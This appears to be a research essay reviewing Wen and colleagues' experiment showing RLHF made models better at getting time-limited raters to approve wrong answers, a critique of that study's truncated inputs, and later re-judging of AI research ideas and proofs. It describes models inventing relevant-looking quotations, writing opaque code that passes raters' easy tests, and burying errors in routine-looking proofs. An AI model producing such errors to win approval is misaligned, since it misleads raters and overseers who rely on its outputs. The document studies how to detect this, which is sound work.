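Wen and colleagues ran one of the few experiments so far that compared a model's wrong answers before and after training for approval. They found that raters accepted many more of the wrong answers after training. The experiment never varied the raters' time, and a later critique found serious faults in the training, but researchers often cite the result as evidence that AI models learn to exploit hurried raters.

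### Three kinds of reward

The study separates three scores that an output can receive. The oracle reward, $R^*$, records whether the output is correct. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a rater with limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic substitute for the rater, usually a reward model.

During training, a model receives only the score $R^{\text{train}}$. If rhetoric raises this score and also persuades real raters, approval can rise while correctness stays the same.

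Exploiting the automatic score alone is less harmful because anyone who looks at the output can reject it. Researchers once trained a model to maximise ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary, and its summaries were barely readable. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether training could also produce errors that people accept.

The reading task used questions from QuALITY, each cut down to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Llama-2-7B, a small language model, chose an option and argued for it. For the programming task, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Each problem comes with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

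The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs. One used a task-specific reward model trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from judges with no time limit. The other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so two easy tests seemed a fair approximation of their checking. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness correlated with the verdicts less strongly, at 0.49.

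### Selected raters and their pay

The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task, mainly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 20 for the programming task, mostly computer science or electronic engineering students. After everyone had judged ten practice items, the researchers dropped readers who always accepted the model's arguments and programmers who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT output. The remaining 35 readers and 10 programmers were probably harder to fool than ordinary raters.

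Readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage on the screen. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups chose one of five confidence levels from 0% to 100%. Only levels above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as rejection. Raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and answering "unsure" paid $2. A programmer guessing at random could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from staying undecided, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities. But the payments favoured neither approval nor rejection, so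 they can't explain why approval rose.

### Where the extra approvals went

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong outputs approved** | | | |
| Before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| After training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| **Verdicts that were mistaken** | | | |
| Before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| After training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
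| **Change in overall approval** | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time, even though they had the passage in front of them.

A short calculation shows where the extra approvals went. Let $a$ be the share of all outputs that raters approve, $e$ the share they judge mistakenly, and $c$ the share that are correct. Adding $a$ and $e$ counts every wrongly approved output twice and every correct output once, so the share of outputs that are wrong but approved is

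$$\frac{a+e-c}{2}.$$

With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, a figure that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) quotes when it presents the study as evidence about standard RLHF. Wrongly approved outputs therefore rose by $(9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3$ points, which is nearly all of the increase in approval. On code, where Wen and colleagues say correctness barely changed, the same calculation attributes about 14 points of the 14.3-point increase in approval to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of correct ones fell by about 5. Training made raters worse at telling right from wrong as well as more generous.

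The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the false approval rates appear to come from only about 100 questions for each comparison. If each output received one verdict, the margin of error on the increase is about 13 points either way, so the true rise on code could be as small as 5 points. Still, between 71% and 76% of readers, and nine of the ten programmers, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so the increase wasn't limited to a few people.

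Raters put no less effort into judging the trained model's answers. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

In a further check on 160 of the questions, the researchers trained models on $R^*$, rewarding them only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less than with the substitute rewards. The convincing errors therefore came from the substitute rewards rather than from training itself.

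### What the raters missed

Before training, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes nonsense or had nothing to do with its answer. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence looked relevant. The trained model was also better at choosing genuine lines to quote. One question asked whether the Belphins, who rule the Earth in a science fiction story, are robots or an alien race. Both versions wrongly chose the aliens and quoted the story in support. A rater noticed that the untrained model's quotation didn't rule out robots, but accepted the trained model's quotations as the evidence needed.

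The untrained model sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other. The trained model contradicted itself less, so raters had fewer of the clues that most often exposed wrong explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater tried, but those from the trained model could pass all three to five. One passed all four of its rater's tests, which left the rater completely sure it was correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. If the rater's tests had been as hard as those in APPS, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance ($0.268^4$) of passing all four. The rater's tests must have been much easier, and ten more of the same kind might not have changed the rater's verdict.

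The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named blocks that let a reader check one step at a time. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. Many raters also began by scanning for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those.

An automatic detector that used a model's internal activity to judge whether a program was flawed did no better than the raters. Other researchers had built this kind of detector for a model deliberately trained to write bad code when a trigger appeared, and there it ranked flawed programs above sound ones 99.3% of the time. On the programs in this study, it did about as well as guessing.

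### No slow verdicts to compare

Wen and colleagues varied the model's training and kept the time limits fixed. The model answered the same questions before and after training but produced different outputs, and no rater saw a question twice. Nobody judged any output again with more time, better tools or more expertise. A difference-in-differences audit of optimised and ordinary errors needs both fast and slow verdicts on each set, and these results would supply only the fast ones. The study therefore can't show that more time would have corrected the verdicts.

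The time limits look tight. Three minutes is far too short to read a QuALITY passage, and programmers used at least nine of their ten minutes on average. The researchers call the limits adequate but not generous, and suggest testing both more and less capable raters.

But the reading model may have learned to exploit raters' limited access to the story rather than their haste. The task-specific reward came from judges who had no time limit but couldn't see the whole text. Training on it raised false approval by 24.1 points, about the same as the 23.5 points from training on quick Chatbot Arena votes. The missing text could explain both increases, especially as neither reward model was given the story.

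### A reward model without the story

That omission is central to the critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They had planned to extend the study, and they reproduced the training result with the general reward. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model supplied with the original code chose B for 88.5% of questions.

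Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the training code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, though the average story has about 5,000. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it didn't in 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. A model trained this way usually can't find the right answer and wouldn't reliably get a higher reward for giving it, but it can still learn to be persuasive.

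To repair the experiment, the critics gave both models the whole story, which required Llama 3.1, a newer language model that can handle long texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote its instructions to describe a checker that marks which quotations really appear in the story. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. A training curve in the critics' appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70% instead. Incomplete answers may explain why the curve starts below the 50% expected from guessing, but the gain is large in both sets of figures.

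Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they also ran the new model and instructions with the old faults put back. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which supports their main point that access to the story made the difference. They add that reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed reward, had already disappeared in this run, since accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. That conclusion depends on defining reward hacking as a fall in accuracy while the reward rises. In the original study accuracy fell by less than two points, and a model that earns more reward without becoming more accurate may still be learning to persuade.

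The programming results have a milder version of the same fault. The software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Because programs cut short by the limit score lower, training may favor dense code, which could partly explain why raters found the programs hard to read.

The critics repaired only one of the three setups because each run took eight powerful processors about three days. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the repaired model's mistakes.

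### Was the missing information a fault?

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was intentional. They argued that a rater with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and that the judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the whole story. They also pointed out that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

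This defence is reasonable for the reward model, because companies do collect verdicts from people who have no sources, and a reward model fitted to those verdicts can learn only what such people can see. But the judges in the debate experiments had help that this reward model lacked, including an opposing debater and software that verified quotations. Without these checks, the model is not penalised for inventing a quotation.

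The defence is weaker for the language model. A developer who wants correct answers about a document would try to supply the document, and would treat an unintended cut as a bug. Some models do have to answer without enough information, but the study presents its training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their objection that the paper never mentions these limits, since a table in its appendix lists each model's inputs and the story isn't among them. But few readers would have realised from that table that the model usually couldn't know the answer.

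### What survives

Whatever caused the models to write this way, the critique doesn't change the evidence that raters made mistakes. Selected raters who had the passage on screen, three minutes and money at stake approved 65% to 70% of the trained reading models' wrong answers, compared with 41% to 47% before training. An auditor can use these wrong answers as examples of errors that win quick approval.

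The evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such errors is much weaker. In the one repaired setup, the model learned to earn more reward by answering correctly, so accuracy rose along with reward. The critique applies less to the code result, since most problem descriptions were complete. But the researchers rewarded programs for passing two easy tests because raters also relied on easy tests. This made some rise in false approval likely from the start, and a company that ran a fuller set of tests during training might not see that rise.

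A model's errors can also become more convincing as its accuracy rises. Suppose raters approved 46.7% of the repaired model's wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would fall from about 24% to 20%, even though raters would be more likely to miss any given error. To find out whether the errors do become more convincing, people would have to judge the repaired model's answers from before and after training.

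Other evidence suggests that training for approval can encourage misleading text. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%. On questions meant to test political neutrality, vague qualifiers rose by about 10 percentage points and true but misleading statements by about 4. These figures describe the model's answers and don't measure whether anyone believed them. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions, but they dispute how much the original experiment adds to the evidence.

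### An experiment to settle the role of time

Researchers could test whether haste caused the mistakes without resolving the dispute about training, by having new raters judge the original models' outputs. The raters, assigned at random, would have three minutes to judge some answers and up to 30 minutes for others. Everyone would have the passage, the same hourly pay and the same bonus for a correct verdict. No rater would see the same question twice.

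The outputs should include wrong answers to the same questions from the model before and after training, along with correct answers from both versions. In a similar design, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) took up to one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem from models at several stages of training, and gave people 45 seconds to judge each one. Balancing correct and incorrect answers lets researchers distinguish better judgment from greater strictness. However, the paper's main experiment used only one time limit.

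The results could follow one of three patterns. The figures here are invented, except that the three-minute rates match those for the task-specific reward.

| | Ordinary errors approved | Trained errors approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three minutes | 41% | 65% | 24 points |
| **After 30 minutes, if:** | | | |
| Time removes the effect of training | 15% | 17% | 2 points |
| Time helps equally with all errors | 15% | 39% | 24 points |
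| Time doesn't help | 41% | 65% | 24 points |

The trained model's errors would have depended on raters' haste only if more time narrowed the gap in approval between the two sets. If approval fell equally for both, giving raters more time would still be worthwhile, but the trained model would keep its advantage even with patient raters.

About 100 questions, as in the original study, would be too few. If verdicts changed about as often as in the worked example of an audit, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be around 15 points either way, which is small enough to detect the gap disappearing but not halving. With 400 questions that both models got wrong, the margin would be about 8 points.

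Adding 100 questions that both models got right makes 1,000 outputs. Judging each one slowly would take up to 500 hours. Judging each one quickly twice, with one of the two verdicts used for the retest control, would take another 100 hours. Repeating a fifth of the slow verdicts would bring the total to about 700 hours, compared with 150 for the original study.

Another group should keep the three-minute limit but have a tool that shows which quotations actually appear in the passage. If these raters rejected most of the invented evidence, they would have needed the tool more than extra time, and a company could supply it cheaply. The tool wouldn't expose genuine quotations taken out of context, so comparing the two kinds of error would show what the extra minutes add.

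More time would probably help raters a good deal on the reading task, since Pang's unhurried readers got most questions right. But those readers hadn't first seen an argument for the wrong option. Recchia's freelancers had seen one, and doing research made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. To test whether the order matters, half of the slow raters could read the passage before they see the model's argument.

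For code, researchers could compare verdicts reached in ten minutes with verdicts reached in an hour, using the APPS tests as an independent check. The outcome is harder to predict, because extra time would help only raters who used it to write more demanding tests or work through the program's logic. The researchers should save every test raters write. If an hour produced 20 easy tests instead of three, the same wrong programs would probably still pass.

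## Research ideas and proofs judged again after long work

A rater can look up a quotation in a story within half an hour, but some AI outputs take even specialists weeks to check. Specialists have judged AI-written research ideas and mathematical proofs by reading them carefully, and some of those verdicts changed after much longer work.

### Ideas judged on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research proposals by a language model with proposals by specialists. All the ideas were new ways of instructing language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or solving maths problems, and one person could test each within three months.

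Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal, which took them 5.5 hours on average. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, of which only about 200 per topic were distinct. The same model then ranked them. Si and colleagues chose it because it was the best of the models they tried at guessing which of two real papers a conference had accepted (71.4% correct). The AI ideas were therefore optimised in a mild sense, because the agent had picked the ones that reviewers seemed most likely to approve, although nobody had trained the model on these reviewers' verdicts.

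A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, spending about 32 minutes on each. On average, they scored the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement, but the difference was statistically significant in only some analyses.

The reviewers hardly agreed on which ideas were good. When Si and colleagues used half of each idea's reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 71.9% for papers submitted to a 2024 conference, whose reviewers could see results.

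### The same ideas after 100 hours

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one research idea, with 24 of the ideas written by AI and 19 by people. The researchers chose their topics but were randomly assigned ideas within them. They spent 103 hours on average, then submitted their code and a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, spending about 53 minutes on each.

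| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ones on all four scores, losing their lead and finishing slightly behind. The reversal is much less certain than the fall, because none of the final differences between AI and human ideas was statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

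The first scores of individual ideas also correlated only weakly with their final scores on most measures. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most on paper tended to excite them less once finished. But with so few ideas and so little agreement between reviewers, the correlation would have been weak even if carrying out the ideas had revealed nothing.

### What changed besides the time

The first reviewers read a plan and had to guess whether it would work, while the second reviewers read a paper with results, so this wasn't purely a case of judging the same thing twice. Some of the first reviewers said they were guessing, and scored an idea assuming its experiments would succeed.

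The researchers who carried out the ideas also made about three small changes to each, such as using a newer model or a more suitable dataset. Si and colleagues checked that these changes did not alter the proposed methods. The new reviewers rated the AI and human projects about equally on faithfulness to the original ideas and on code quality, so careless work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the difference.

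The second panel came from a similar population to the first but wasn't the same group. It may have been stricter, since scores for the human ideas also fell, by 0.6 points overall. The extra fall for the AI ideas is therefore more informative than their total fall.

Regression to the mean may explain part of that extra fall. The AI ideas that people carried out started with an average overall score of 5.38, while all 49 ideas that the agent ranked highest in the 2024 study averaged 4.83. Some of this gap was probably due to luck. If all of it was, and if the human ideas had started with scores that were too low by chance, luck would account for about 0.65 of the 1.35-point difference in overall scores. More than half of the extra fall would remain on each of the four measures.

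A retest control, with four new reviewers reading each of the 43 original proposals, would have shown how much the scores change when nobody does any experiments. It would have taken about 90 hours, compared with the roughly 4,400 spent carrying out the ideas.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea can't change whether somebody had it before. Perhaps the finished papers made it easier to see how much the ideas drew on earlier work. But the overall score in the second study was closely correlated with all the others, so reviewers who were disappointed by the results may also have marked everything down. In that case, the first verdict on novelty may have been better.

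### Weaknesses on the page and weaknesses in the results

Some of the faults that reviewers found in the finished projects were already present in the proposals, which had to include a step-by-step plan for the experiments. One AI idea, for instance, used different measures from earlier work on the same problem. A more patient reader could have noticed that without any results, although reviewers seem to examine a plan more closely once they have numbers.

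Other faults appeared only when someone tried the idea. A method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was hardly better than asking a model to be empathetic, which even an expert could not have learned by rereading the proposal.

Six of the AI ideas included human evaluation, which the researchers who carried them out replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal said the planned analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that there had been no human evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas didn't alter the main result, so these plans explain only a small part of it. But a model could learn to exploit reviewers by including plans like these, because an ambitious study is easy to propose and reviewers of a proposal don't see how much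 time and money it would take to run.

The comparison can't show that selecting ideas for approval caused the larger fall, because the human ideas came from different authors. A better test would have researchers carry out some of the agent's highest-ranked ideas and a random sample of its others. If scores fell more for the highest-ranked ideas, selection would be a likely cause.

### A proof that seemed right for less than a week

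In principle, a reader who knows the field can check a proof just by reading it, without running an experiment, so a changed verdict should mean that the first reader missed something.

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians started First Proof, a test of whether AI systems could answer research questions that the organisers had solved but whose solutions they had not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions in *First Proof* and released their solutions on 13 February, with comments on the mistakes that publicly available models had made in trial runs.

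OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes one changed verdict. The company published its internal model's attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, and at first believed the answer to problem 2 was probably correct. By 20 February it had decided the answer was wrong, citing the organisers' commentary and further community analysis. It still thought at least five of the other proofs were very likely correct.

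OpenAI didn't identify the faulty step. The organisers' commentary describes an attempt at the same problem by a different model, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The model correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral isn't zero. It then chose a function that would make this obvious, and justified the choice with a supposedly standard result. But no function of the required kind can have the property the model claimed. OpenAI's internal model may have made a similar mistake, but this is only a guess, based on the fact that the commentary helped to change the company's mind.

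This case also doesn't isolate the effect of time. The first verdict came from the company that had built the model, and it's unclear whether any outside specialist had approved the proof of problem 2. The people who corrected the verdict could also compare the proof with the organisers' solution.

Longer checking can also confirm a first verdict. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI solution to an open problem that three outside experts judged to be new and probably correct. Those experts and the mathematician who posed the problem have since verified most of it. More time does not always resolve a disagreement, however. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that a month after the first round of First Proof, six proofs by Google's system appeared correct, though specialists still disagreed about one of them.

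### Why specialists miss errors in AI proofs

Mathematicians rarely check every line of a proof with equal care. They look for the difficult step, and they trust an author who handles the subject fluently to get the routine parts right. This trust can be misplaced when an AI wrote the proof. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Howlett that the models make mistakes that no human who knew the vocabulary would make. The mathematician Daniel Litt said the models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

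Even an expert who knows that a proof must be wrong can struggle to find the error. Problem 8 was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. Abouzaid could tell that one model's argument had a gap, because it adjusted the surface near each corner and edge without showing that the adjustments were compatible. It took a careful reading to find the false claim that the regions around the edges could be kept apart from those around the corners. Every edge ends at a corner, so the regions have to overlap.

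For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 AI solutions. At least two specialists judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. They repeatedly found that the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing only "standard arguments". A reader who gives each page equal time will therefore spend most of it on routine steps that are correct.

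The referees judged the solutions at a two-day meeting, whereas peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American, so their verdicts may be fast by the standards of the field. They could pass a solution that contained an error if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and that nobody would need to review the fix. This rule is practical, but it means that some of the passed solutions depend on fixes that nobody has made. Having new referees judge the same solutions over several months would show how many still pass.

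### How slow the slow verdict has to be

The specialist reviewers spent 32 minutes on a two-page proposal, which by most standards is enough for a careful reading, but they could not check whether the idea would work in that time. Their verdict on that question was therefore still a snap judgment, though half an hour could be plenty for judging whether the proposal was clear. An auditor should base the slow condition on what it would take to find out whether an output is good, which may be an experiment or a month of use rather than a longer reading.

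Few auditors can afford to have every AI-generated idea carried out. In the 2025 study, paying researchers to carry out 43 ideas cost roughly $114,000, not including computing and reviews. A small random sample is the realistic choice, because carrying out only the ideas that reviewers liked best would bring back regression to the mean.

Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past projects to predict which new ideas will work, then using its predictions to reward systems that generate ideas. Evans's warning about optimising for a substitute applies here too, so researchers would have to keep carrying out some of the proposals.

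Mathematicians can get a reliable second verdict on a proof with less human work if it is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended, but they don't have to search long calculations for mistakes. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October 2026 release of more than 700 AI-written manuscripts had Lean proofs. Three of the manuscripts were withdrawn within two days because of an error. For the results without Lean proofs, the slow verdict still depends on specialists finding time to read them.
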